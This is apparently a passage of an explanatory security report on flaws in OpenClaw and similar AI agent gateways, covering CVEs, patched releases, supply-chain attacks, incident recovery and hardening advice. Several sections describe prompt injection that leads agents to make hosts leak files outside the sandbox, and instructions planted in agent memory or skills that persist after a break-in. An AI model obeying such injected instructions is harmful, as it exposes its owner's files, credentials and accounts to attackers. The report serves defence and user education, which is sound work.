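OpenAI runs the programme and supplies its models. It also hired Steinberger, supports the project's foundation and had already given the maintainers Codex Security. The audit was independent in that another company's engineers reviewed the findings, but OpenAI, its sponsor, had a stake in the project.

OpenAI could benefit from either result. A long list of serious flaws would advertise its models, while a mild result would help a project whose creator it employs. Trail of Bits has a reputation to protect, and nothing suggests that anyone softened the findings. But the maintainers control disclosure under the programme's rules, and so far the public has mainly their account. A report from Trail of Bits stating the scope and listing the findings would largely settle whether that account is complete and accurate.

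### The two releases that contain the fixes

The maintainers put the fixes into versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33, which suit different owners. ThreatCluster's *OpenClaw 2.0 Update Enhances Security Controls Amid Scrutiny* (2026) dates version 2026.8.1, also known as OpenClaw 2.0, to 30 August and reports 933 contributors. According to Webteractive's *OpenClaw 2.0*, 569 of them were first-time contributors, and the release contained about half of all the changes the project had ever merged.

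Owners who installed OpenClaw 2.0 for the audit's fixes also got a great deal of new code. Pogorelec (2026), in *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, describes a rebuilt browser app and a new way of storing conversations. Because the maintainers also put the fixes into the July line, the auditors probably worked largely on code older than 2.0. It is unclear how much of the new code they examined.

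In the new shared sessions, an administrator can let other people read a live conversation with the agent, suggest or draft messages, or take part fully. The gateway has to enforce these limits at every step and stop applying the old ones when the administrator changes them. These sessions deserve particular attention because the audit had found recurring mistakes in this kind of enforcement.

The release also improved security. TechSpot reports that OpenClaw now keeps passwords and keys out of the chat history and the text sent to the model. One-time approvals expire if an automated job changes what it does, which addresses the problem of a job running something other than what was approved.

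Even a small update can introduce new flaws. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw 2026.6.6 < 2026.6.8 Authorization Bypass via Message Mutations* describes a high-severity flaw that affected versions from 2026.6.6 until the fix in 2026.6.9. Owners who stayed on an earlier version were never exposed to it.

Version 2026.7.33 was meant for people who prefer fewer changes. ClawBeat calls it a long-term support release, but OpenClaw's *On the Road to LTS* calls these versions "extended-stable" and presents them as a step towards official long-term support. Each month, the maintainers start from an existing release and add security and reliability fixes from later ones. The numbering begins at 33 to distinguish these versions from ordinary releases.

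OpenClaw's *Release policy* ends support for each monthly line when the main version moves into the next month, so support for the July line should have ended when the September releases began. An owner who chose 2026.7.33 for stability and did not upgrade would soon have stopped receiving fixes. The extended-stable releases leave out the phone and desktop apps, which owners have to update separately.

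### Flaws published after the audit

On 26 September, five days after ClawBeat's summary, new OpenClaw entries appeared in the CVE catalogue, including the Slack and Teams flaws fixed in 2026.8.1. The newest entries on stack.watch include five more OpenClaw flaws, all fixed in 2026.7.1.

The most dangerous of the five flaws let someone other than the owner use a chat command to add a program to the gateway's settings. When the gateway loaded those settings, it would run the program with its own privileges. Another flaw let a person request a conversation export that only the owner was supposed to receive. A third affected Signal, where an owner can approve a command by reacting to a message. OpenClaw could treat a reaction to unrelated text as a response to a waiting request, so a thumbs-up on that text might have approved a command.

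Stack.watch does not name the people who found these flaws. Some may be the audit's own findings.

The same group included five flaws in ClawHub, the skill registry. One let a skill's original publisher transfer or delete the skill even after the organisation that owned it had removed the publisher's rights. Updating a gateway does not fix registry flaws. The maintainers installed the repaired code on the ClawHub website on 11 September.

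None of the OpenClaw entries lists 2026.8.1 as vulnerable, but this is weak evidence that the version is safe, because under coordinated disclosure a new release usually has no listed flaws at first. The flaws fixed in 2026.7.1, for example, entered the catalogue only after 2026.8.1 had replaced that version.

The catalogue can also be misleading about version 2026.7.33. A scanner that compares only version numbers will flag it for the Slack and Teams flaws even if the maintainers added both fixes. An owner would have to check that version's release notes to see whether they did.

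## The same flaws in other gateways

Owners who are tired of OpenClaw's security updates can switch to another agent gateway, such as Nanobot, Hermes Agent or NanoClaw. Switching would help if OpenClaw's flaws came mainly from its hurried development. But some developers of other gateways have made similar mistakes, which suggests that the flaws come from the difficulty of connecting chat apps and browsers to a powerful agent. Other gateways have far fewer documented flaws than OpenClaw, which has hundreds of advisories, but that may only be because fewer people have looked for them.

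### Nanobot's WhatsApp bridge

Nanobot is a lightweight personal assistant. It connects to WhatsApp through a bridge, a small server that holds the owner's WhatsApp session and exchanges messages with the agent over a WebSocket.

By default, Nanobot's WhatsApp bridge listened on every network interface and had no login (CVE-2026-2577). According to Tenable's *Nanobot Unauthenticated WhatsApp Session Hijack via WebSocket Bridge* (2026), anyone who could reach its port could read incoming messages, send messages as the owner, and capture the QR codes used to link devices to WhatsApp. On a home computer, the port was usually reachable only by others on the same network, but on a rented server without a firewall, anyone on the internet could reach it.

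Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, gives the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 in *CVE-2026-2577* (2026). In an assessment included in GCVE (2026), CISA lists no known attacks but judges that one would be easy to automate.

Tenable asked Nanobot's developers for a security contact on 6 February and again on 12 February. The developers replied that day, and Tenable sent them the details. They released a fix the next day in version 0.1.3.post7.

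Nanobot's default was riskier than the one behind OpenClaw's open control panels, because it opened a port to the network even if the owner changed no settings and added no proxy. The reported damage was narrower, though. Tenable describes control of the WhatsApp account, but not of the agent's tools or the machine.

The fix moved the bridge to the loopback address and added an optional token that was off by default. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-35589*, the bridge still did not check the Origin header, so any website the owner visited could connect to it through the browser and take over the WhatsApp session. Version 0.1.5 fixed this second flaw, which became public on 14 April, two months after the first fix.

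OpenClaw's gateway lacked the same check in CVE-2026-25253, and depthfirst published that attack 12 days before Nanobot's first fix. Nanobot's version was easier to exploit because a page attacking OpenClaw also needed a stolen token, while Nanobot's bridge required no secret by default.

OSV's *CVE-2026-35589* (2026) scores the second flaw 8.0, on the assumption that the attack is hard to carry out. vuln.today's *CVE-2026-35589* (2026) shows that the score rose to 9.3 on 24 July, the formula's result if the attack is easy. The higher score fits the bridge better, since a page only had to open a connection. By July, however, Chrome was already asking users for permission before a public page could open one.

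### Hermes Agent and NanoClaw

Hermes Agent, made by the AI company Nous Research, has had flaws in three of the same places as OpenClaw: the gateway's login, webhooks and chat allowlists.

The login flaw, CVE-2026-7112, was in the server that other programs use to send requests to the agent. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7112* (2026), dated 27 April, locates the flaw in version 0.8.0, calls the attack difficult and gives it a severity score of 5.6. A reposted advisory, *Hermes-Agent Unauthenticated RCE via API Server Default Config*, rates the flaw critical. If its title is accurate, a stranger could run commands on a gateway with default settings. That would resemble OpenClaw's default before January, when OpenClaw began to require a token or password.

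INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7113* (2026) describes missing authentication on the webhook route. The flaw involves the option `_INSECURE_NO_AUTH`, and its seriousness depends on who can enable it. If only the owner can, it is like OpenClaw's `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, a deliberate choice that OpenClaw's maintainers would not accept as a flaw. If an outsider can, it is as serious as OpenClaw accepting unsigned requests from Telnyx.

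Two later flaws affect how gateways check chat senders. In July, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-14627* (2026) reported a fault in the function that decides whether a Discord user may talk to the agent. Positive Technologies' *Nousresearch · Hermes-Agent · CVE-2026-17432* describes a fault in the adapter for SimpleX, a private messaging app, where the check relied on a contact ID that an attacker could manipulate. The Discord flaw affects the same kind of check as OpenClaw's display-name flaws, but it is unclear whether a changeable name caused it.

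Attack code for all four flaws is public. Developers have patched the SimpleX flaw, but according to INCIBE, the project had not responded to the other three reports when the entries appeared. Those three flaws affect different parts of the program but have identical scores under each version of the CVSS formula, so the scores are little help in deciding which matters most.

NanoClaw's documented flaws mostly concern what the agent may do after it receives a message. vuln.today lists CVE-2026-56402, which let an outsider approve or reject requests because the code treated knowing the ID of NanoClaw's question as permission to answer it. NanoClaw's developers fixed this in version 2.1.17. A related flaw in OpenClaw let a client without the approval scope send `/approve` in a chat.

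INCIBE's *CVE-2026-17433* (2026), published on 26 July, describes another faulty approval, for connecting the agent to a new tool server. An attacker needed access to the machine to exploit the flaw. The entry covers versions up to 2.0.64, and it is unclear whether 2.1.17 also fixes this flaw.

NanoClaw runs its agents in containers, and that boundary also needed more than one fix. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7875* (2026) describes a flaw, with a severity score of 9.3, that let an agent misled by prompt injection make the host read files outside the folder for outgoing attachments. Seven weeks later, OSV's *CVE-2026-56692* (2026) reported that the host checked an attachment's name but not where a link led, so an agent could give a harmless name to a link to a private file and the host would send that file. Both flaws are closer to the Claw Chain flaws that let an attacker reach files outside OpenClaw's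 sandbox, and neither involves login.

### Products derived from OpenClaw

A product built from OpenClaw's code inherits any flaws in the version its developers copied. Later fixes reach its users only after those developers add them and release an update. In the meantime, attackers can study OpenClaw's public fix to learn what to try. The product may also number its versions differently, so its users can't check whether they have the fix by comparing their version number with the one in OpenClaw's advisory.

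*Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites a comparison that found significant security weaknesses in OpenClaw and five related products (AutoClaw, QClaw, KimiClaw, MaxClaw and ArkClaw). The comparison does not show which of OpenClaw's patches each product contains or how late they arrive. An agent can also fail such a test through prompt injection alone.

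### LiteLLM, a gateway for whole organisations

Companies use LiteLLM, which is not a personal agent, to route their programs' requests to model providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it stores the API keys for all of them. OpenClaw treats everyone who shares a gateway as trusted. LiteLLM is designed to guarantee administrators that ordinary users cannot change its settings, so a missing permission check directly breaks that guarantee.

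On 13 October 2026, the security company Check Point described two such failures in the LiteLLM gateway. According to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, CVE-2026-35029 let even users with read-only access change the gateway's configuration. They could then read files on the server, replace the administrator's password or run their own code. CVE-2026-59823 let any user send the gateway's requests to an outside server, along with the provider's API key.

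Neither flaw was new. Müller writes in *Broken Access Control in Config Endpoint in LiteLLM* that he found the first on 24 February, wrote to LiteLLM's developers two days later, had to ask again on 10 March, and saw a patch on 1 April. News reports in October generally said version 1.83.9 fixed both flaws, but according to Clubic's *LiteLLM : deux failles permettaient de voler des clés API d'IA*, version 1.83.0 had already fixed the first, and 1.83.9 fixed the second on 17 April.

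TechRadar's *Security flaws found in top open source AI gateway* gives the configuration flaw a score of 8.7 and the stolen keys a score of 5.3. The 5.3 seems too low for a flaw that lets any user run up bills on the company's account.

The LiteLLM flaw that exposed API keys closely resembles the malicious-link flaw in OpenClaw's control panel. Both programs let someone change the destination, then send it the credential meant for the old one. LiteLLM's developers have had to fix this problem repeatedly. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Trying to Turn LiteLLM's Connection-Test Into a Key-Exfiltration Channel* traces one case to 2024 and reports that attackers in 2026 mostly tried a variant that the old patch didn't cover.

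On 2 September, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) recorded yet another case. LiteLLM checked requests for attempts to change the address, but it missed some settings and some ways of writing them. Users who followed the October advice and installed only 1.83.9 were therefore still exposed to a flaw that had been public for six weeks. They were also missing other fixes:

| Flaw | What went wrong | First fixed version |
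|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-35029 | Any user could change the configuration | 1.83.0 |
| CVE-2026-42271 | Any user could make a test feature run commands | 1.83.7 |
| CVE-2026-59823 | Any user could redirect requests that carried API keys | 1.83.9 |
| CVE-2026-47101 and two others | Together, they let an ordinary user become an administrator and run code | 1.83.14 |
| CVE-2026-59822 | A caller whose key failed the check could still use tools | 1.84.0 |
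| CVE-2026-84377 | Users could again redirect API keys | 1.88.6 or 1.96.2, depending on the release line |

Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* gives the three combined flaws a score of 9.9. The flaw fixed in 1.84.0 is the one most like OpenClaw's unverified token. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-59822* (2026) explains that when a key failed the check, LiteLLM could replace the result with an empty identity and continue, so a made-up key was enough to pass authentication.

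CVE-2026-42271 also shows how a flaw in a shared component can make another flaw worse. Exploiting it normally required a valid LiteLLM key, but Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* (2026) reports that a flaw in Starlette, the library that handles LiteLLM's web requests, let attackers do it without one. CISA confirmed in June that attackers were exploiting the LiteLLM flaw, but it is unknown whether they also used the Starlette flaw.

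Attackers also tried to change LiteLLM's configuration. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* describes decoy servers that received about 1,000 such requests between February and June. The first came on 7 April, the day after the catalogue entry for CVE-2026-35029 appeared. The vast majority of visitors sent either no key or a default master key, and none used a low-privilege account, although Zenity Labs presents the requests as exploitation of the flaw. Anyone with the master key is already an administrator, so the patch would not have stopped those who guessed it. LiteLLM requires no login until the owner sets a master key, as was once true of OpenClaw.

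In October, eight days after Check Point's report, an attacker published a malicious LiteLLM update, version 1.107.0, through the project's own release process. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that it stole credentials whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The update was on PyPI, the main public source of Python packages, for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times.

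LiteLLM's developers at first suspected a recently patched vulnerability. Their later analysis, summarised in The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM*, found that someone had published a master key by mistake in May. The team noticed the mistake but never revoked the key. In October, the attacker used it to obtain the GitHub credentials of the organisation's owner and then of two engineers. These credentials were enough to approve the release because the team had relaxed its approval rule that week.

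### Small programs and close scrutiny

After an earlier malicious LiteLLM release in March, Nvidia's Jim Fan recommended lean, custom-built programs instead of long chains of other people's code, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware*. This is good advice against malicious updates, since a program that depends on fewer packages gives attackers fewer to tamper with. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar attack on Axios, a library for web requests, in which an attacker stole the publishing credentials and released a malicious version that affected OpenClaw installations.

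The case for small programs is weaker for login flaws. A small gateway has fewer routes on which a developer can forget the login check, and one person may be able to read all of its code. But a program can also be small because its developers left checks out. Nanobot's bridge, for example, had no login, and OpenClaw's developers had to add 691 lines to make its sandbox settings safe.

The number of published flaws cannot settle the question either. OpenClaw's maintainers received a large number of reports and published the valid ones themselves. If a project does not answer reports, as INCIBE records for Hermes Agent, its flaws become public only if the people who found them publish them. In a fair comparison, the same testers would spend equal time on each program and count the flaws that a stranger could exploit with the default settings.

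A gateway that someone writes only for themselves would probably never appear in such a comparison. Attackers would have less reason to study it, but nobody else would look for its flaws or warn its owner about them.

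## What to do after installing a patch

Updating any gateway replaces only its code. If an intruder got in before the update, any access token they copied keeps working until the owner replaces it, and any model provider key they copied works until the provider cancels it. The intruder may also have paired their own device, approved a new chat contact, scheduled a task or switched off the approval prompts. The gateway saves such changes as if the owner had made them, and the new version normally keeps them.

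Changes to the agent's memory are harder to notice. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026), a Russian chronology of OpenClaw's security problems, explains that the agent keeps its memory in text files and a local database. An instruction planted there can influence the agent long after the break-in. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment in which attacks that planted lasting instructions in the agent's workspace succeeded 95.5 per cent of the time, even against models that resisted a single injected message. An added skill poses a similar danger because it also contains instructions the model follows.

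### From a suspected theft to a clean installation

Suppose an owner ran version 2026.1.24-3 on a desktop computer in January and followed a link that opened the control panel. A few days later they installed 2026.1.29, which fixed the malicious-link flaw. In October they find a paired device they do not recognise, so someone may have copied the token before the update.

OpenClaw's *Operator incident response* tells owners to contain the problem, replace secrets, audit the gateway and collect evidence. It doesn't mention paired devices, scheduled tasks or memory files, and doesn't explain when to reinstall, so the owner in this example needs a longer list of steps.

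Operators first stop the gateway, which on a Mac may mean quitting the desktop app that supervises it. Before restarting it, they limit it to the loopback address and turn off Tailscale Serve and Funnel. They also disable private messages in risky chat apps and remove any allowlist entry that admits everyone.

The next step is to copy the logs and OpenClaw's data folder to another disk. By default the logs are in `/tmp`, a folder that many systems empty on restart. The copy is useful as evidence, but restoring all of it would bring back whatever the intruder added. Pogorelec also recommends a verified backup before upgrading to OpenClaw 2.0, which moves conversations into a new database.

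The owner should update before replacing secrets, because older versions sometimes kept accepting revoked ones. GCVE (2026) describes a flaw, fixed in 2026.5.26, that let a paired device regain access as a node after the owner revoked its token. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53830* (2026), versions before 2026.4.22 could still accept old Slack and Zalo webhook secrets after the owner reloaded the new ones.

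The University of Toronto advises turning off automatic downloads from npm, a public registry of software packages, and reviewing each package before installing it. This helps against malicious releases like those that reached LiteLLM's users. But few owners can review a package, and until they update, attackers can still exploit the known flaws in their old version.

A new version has no effect until the gateway restarts with it, so the owner should check which version the running gateway reports. The owner should check the companion apps on other devices separately.

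Operators then replace the gateway's token, including the copies on other machines that connect to it. They also replace the credentials for model providers and chat apps. They have to cancel each old key with its provider, not just delete it from OpenClaw. If the gateway reads its password from an environment variable, a new password takes effect only after the gateway restarts.

The chat accounts need a separate check. Xakep reports that O'Reilly found a public panel displaying the link and QR codes for adding a device to someone's Signal account, and that anyone who used them could have taken full control of the account. A new gateway token would not disconnect a phone linked this way, so the owner would have to remove it in Signal.

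Next, the owner removes every paired device they cannot identify and checks the scopes of the others. Removing a device now also ends its existing connection, according to *v2026.8.1*, the release notes for OpenClaw 2.0.

When an owner accepts a chat contact's pairing code, OpenClaw stores the approval in a separate file and combines it with the allowlist in the main settings. Someone who reads only the main settings would not see a contact the intruder had approved.

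The owner should next review scheduled tasks. OpenClaw 2.0 lists the standing approvals that let a task repeat a command without new approval, along with the exact command and how often the task has used it. If the owner revokes one, the task needs approval again before its next run. The owner should also check for recent changes to the gateway's address, login, chat policies and plugins.

The command `openclaw security audit --deep` finds many dangerous settings, but its results don't show whether the owner or an intruder chose them. Its automatic repair covers only a few things, such as open group policies and file permissions, and does not replace tokens or remove devices.

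No command can identify which memories are genuine, so the owner has to read the memory and instruction files and delete anything they can't account for. They should also remove unfamiliar skills, even if a scanner doesn't flag them. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 skill submissions in which three scanners all agreed on only 0.69 per cent of the skills that any of them flagged.

The logs and conversation records may show approvals or commands that the owner never requested. Such entries can confirm a break-in, but their absence doesn't rule one out, because an intruder who can run commands can also edit the logs. The OpenClaw project asks that reports to its maintainers include the time, the version, the relevant records with secrets removed, and whether anyone could reach the gateway from another machine.

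In this example the owner should rebuild the machine. The stolen token carried administrator scopes, and the standard setup runs commands on the host without requiring approval, so an intruder could have installed a program unrelated to OpenClaw. No check inside the gateway would find that program, and it could copy the new keys as the owner entered them.

To rebuild, the owner cancels the old keys from another device, erases the machine and reinstalls the operating system. They then install the current version of OpenClaw, pair their devices again, and bring back only files they have checked. They put new keys only on the rebuilt machine. Cleaning up step by step is enough when the possible damage is clearly limited, for example if a stranger could only chat with an agent that had no tools.

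### Evidence of real attacks

It is hard to tell how many owners need such a recovery, because reports of "attacks" on OpenClaw cover very different events. The companies that found the malicious-link and ClawJacked flaws built working attacks, which proved that a takeover was possible but not that anyone had carried one out against a real victim. Fogel and Cohen's decoy recorded real attempts, but it held nothing to steal.

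O'Reilly got into real installations to expose the problem, which proves that strangers could get in. According to Xakep, he checked a few dozen panels by hand and found eight with no protection. This suggests that the eight came from that small group, not from the 1,800 panels mentioned in other reports.

Criminals have also attacked OpenClaw's users without exploiting a flaw in the gateway. Xakep reports that infostealers, malware that copies stored credentials and files, now search for the files that define an agent. This malware already runs on the owner's computer, so a gateway update does not stop it. Zheng and colleagues report that after the malicious release of the Axios library, a security product found traces of the malicious code running on affected computers.

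The evidence of takeovers through the gateway's own flaws is less clear. Zheng and colleagues write that such risks have led to real incidents, but their example is a flaw, CVE-2026-25253, not an identified victim. They also wrongly attribute that flaw to a login exemption for local connections.

The security company VulnCheck has had CVE-2026-25253 on its own list of exploited flaws since 19 February 2026, according to the vulnerability site Exploit Intel. This is a stronger sign of exploitation, but the entry alone does not show who was attacked or whether the attack succeeded.

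CISA's *Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Catalog* is the US government's list of flaws that attackers have used in practice. In April 2026, OpenCVE, a service that tracks CVE entries, still showed CVE-2026-25253 as unlisted. vuln.today also found no listing for a later flaw that let forbidden commands run on Windows, which OpenClaw fixed in version 2026.7.1. These two checks don't cover OpenClaw's hundreds of other flaws or anything CISA has added since.

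A missing entry would be weak evidence that a flaw is harmless, because few people who run an agent at home have anyone to investigate a break-in, and an intruder using a valid token looks much like the owner in the logs.

### Protections that last longer than a patch

A patch fixes a known flaw. Some protections also help against flaws that nobody has reported yet, and the cases of 2026 show where each would have worked:

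| Protection | What it would have stopped | What it would not have stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Separate machine | ClawJacked's silent pairing, if the browser ran on another machine | Most other break-ins, though it limits what an intruder can reach |
| No public access | Strangers opening the January panels or reaching plugin addresses that skipped the login | The malicious link and ClawJacked, which came through the owner's browser |
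| Long random token | ClawJacked's password guessing | Theft of the token through the malicious link |
| Few permissions | Dangerous commands from chat senders mistaken for the owner | An intruder with administrator scopes, who can restore the tools |
| Sandbox switched on | Much of the damage that injected instructions could do to the host | An intruder with administrator scopes, who can switch the sandbox off |

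A separate machine is the most dependable of these, because an intruder cannot remove it by changing the gateway's settings. It also makes rebuilding much easier, since the owner's documents are elsewhere. A separate user account on the same computer is cheaper and still keeps the agent away from the owner's files, but connections from the owner's browser to the gateway are still local. Neither protects an email account that the agent can open, so giving the agent its own accounts also helps.

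Keeping the gateway off the public internet also has drawbacks. An owner who wants the control panel on their phone needs a private network such as Tailscale, and chat apps that deliver messages by webhook need a public address.

A random token is the easiest protection to add. TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'* urged users to install version 2026.2.25 after ClawJacked. That update slowed password guessing but left owners' weak passwords in place.

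OpenClaw publishes a "hardened baseline" for permissions. It requires a token, keeps the gateway on the loopback address, requires unknown WhatsApp contacts to pair first, and blocks the agent from running commands, accessing files and using automation. With these settings the agent can do little more than chat, and most people install OpenClaw to do more than that. The owner then restores individual tools for agents they trust. The researcher Shea-Blymyer told Fortune (2026) that such systems become both more interesting and more dangerous as people give them more access.

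OpenClaw also suggests using a second agent, without dangerous tools, to read web pages and other untrusted text and summarize it for the main agent. Injected instructions then first reach an agent that can do little with them. Some may survive in the summary, so the main agent still needs its own limits.

### What OpenClaw 2.0 changed and what it left

OpenClaw 2.0, released in August 2026, made several of these protections automatic. Pogorelec reports that setup now blocks a network installation that would have no login. The control panel now clears the stored password when the owner switches gateways, which addresses the mistake behind the malicious link. The owner also sees an external plugin's permissions before installing it, and OpenClaw prompts the owner again if an update needs more permissions.

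Some of the changes affect only new installations or new conversations. For example, an owner can now limit a conversation to read-only access, but existing conversations keep the old rules until someone changes them. Plugins that were already enabled also keep their access. An updated gateway may therefore be less protected than a fresh installation of the same version, which is another reason to rebuild after a break-in.

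The release also added automatic approval for machines that join as nodes from the owner's private network, if the gateway can verify their identity over SSH, a protocol for logging in to other computers. This is safer than trusting a network address, but it is on by default, so owners who want to approve every machine themselves have to switch it off.

The release left two important defaults unchanged. The agent still runs commands directly on the host unless the owner turns on a sandbox, and the new store for passwords and keys does not encrypt them on disk. In its article on the release, The Register criticized the lack of encryption, among other things.

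OpenClaw states both limitations in the release notes, and it calls running commands without approval "intentional UX" for a single trusted owner. In its release announcement, OpenClaw describes easier installation as the original aim and does not discuss the sandbox.

The criticism of the secrets store is fair, but encrypting it would offer limited protection. A gateway that starts unattended must be able to unlock its own secrets, so malware running under the same account could often unlock them too. Encryption would help more against someone who copied only the files. The sandbox default matters more because it applies to owners who never open the settings, and easier installation will probably bring more of them.

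### What users recommend to each other

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines the problems that OpenClaw's users and developers report in public. The researchers, from York University in Canada, collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 GitHub issues labelled as security problems. They kept the 162 posts and 180 issues that described a concrete concern.

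More than a third of the identified weaknesses involved access, such as open gateways and excessive permissions. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18 per cent, and injection, including prompt injection, 17 per cent.

The comments under the 162 posts contained 543 practical suggestions. Limiting the agent's access was the most common, at 27 per cent. For instance, one user recommended giving the agent a GitHub token that could only propose changes to code. Isolating the agent made up 17 per cent, monitoring it 14 per cent, and checking skills and plugins 12 per cent. Protecting credentials, requiring human approval and restricting network access each made up 10 per cent, and updating was not a separate category.

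These percentages show only what people recommend, because the study did not test whether the suggestions work. Akhond and colleagues also caution that they did not confirm the reported weaknesses and that public posts may over-represent visible failures.

The study may also have missed many relevant posts. Two language models did the first sorting, and the researchers checked 200 of the posts that both had rejected and found no mistakes. With a sample that small, the error rate could still be about 1.5 per cent. Across roughly 24,000 rejected posts, that would be 360 missed reports, more than twice the number the study kept.

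Akhond and colleagues conclude that developers should build these protections into the agent instead of leaving them to users. The 2026 cases support this, because an owner can choose a strong token, but only the developers can make the gateway check it on every route.

### Official guidance and the advice to non-experts

Governments have mostly told people to be cautious. According to Zheng and colleagues, joint guidance from 2026 by Australia's cyber security agency and its foreign partners classed autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors for that year. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) warns that OpenClaw has limited built-in security controls and that users should be ready to add their own. Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies went further and warned staff not to install OpenClaw on office devices, according to Infosecurity Magazine's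 *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw*.

TechTarget's *OpenClaw security best practices for CISOs* recommends that companies log everything the agent does and allow only skills that staff have checked. It also cites Microsoft's advice to treat the program that runs the agent as untrusted. Few home users could follow all of this advice.

Some experts therefore doubt that non-experts should run an agent gateway. Cardiet advised people who do not understand proxies to keep OpenClaw off public servers. Shea-Blymyer told Fortune that most average users are unlikely to fully understand the security problems. Even O'Reilly, who advises OpenClaw on security, told Infosecurity Magazine that there is "no perfectly secure set-up" and that he would not give an agent unrestricted access to his business.

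Zheng and colleagues reply that non-technical users can protect themselves if someone explains the risks plainly. They describe seven kinds of risk, give simple steps for each, and offer an OpenClaw skill that applies important security settings automatically. Their approach is realistic, since many people will install OpenClaw whatever experts advise.

A checklist works better for setting up a gateway than for recovering one. A beginner can follow instructions to choose a random token or switch on a sandbox. Deciding whether an intruder wrote a line in a memory file takes knowledge that a checklist can't provide, and the beginner also has to trust any skill that changes security settings. A beginner who still wants an agent would be safest running it on a spare computer with new accounts used only for the agent. After a suspected break-in, they could then cancel the accounts and erase the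 machine without working out what the intruder did.
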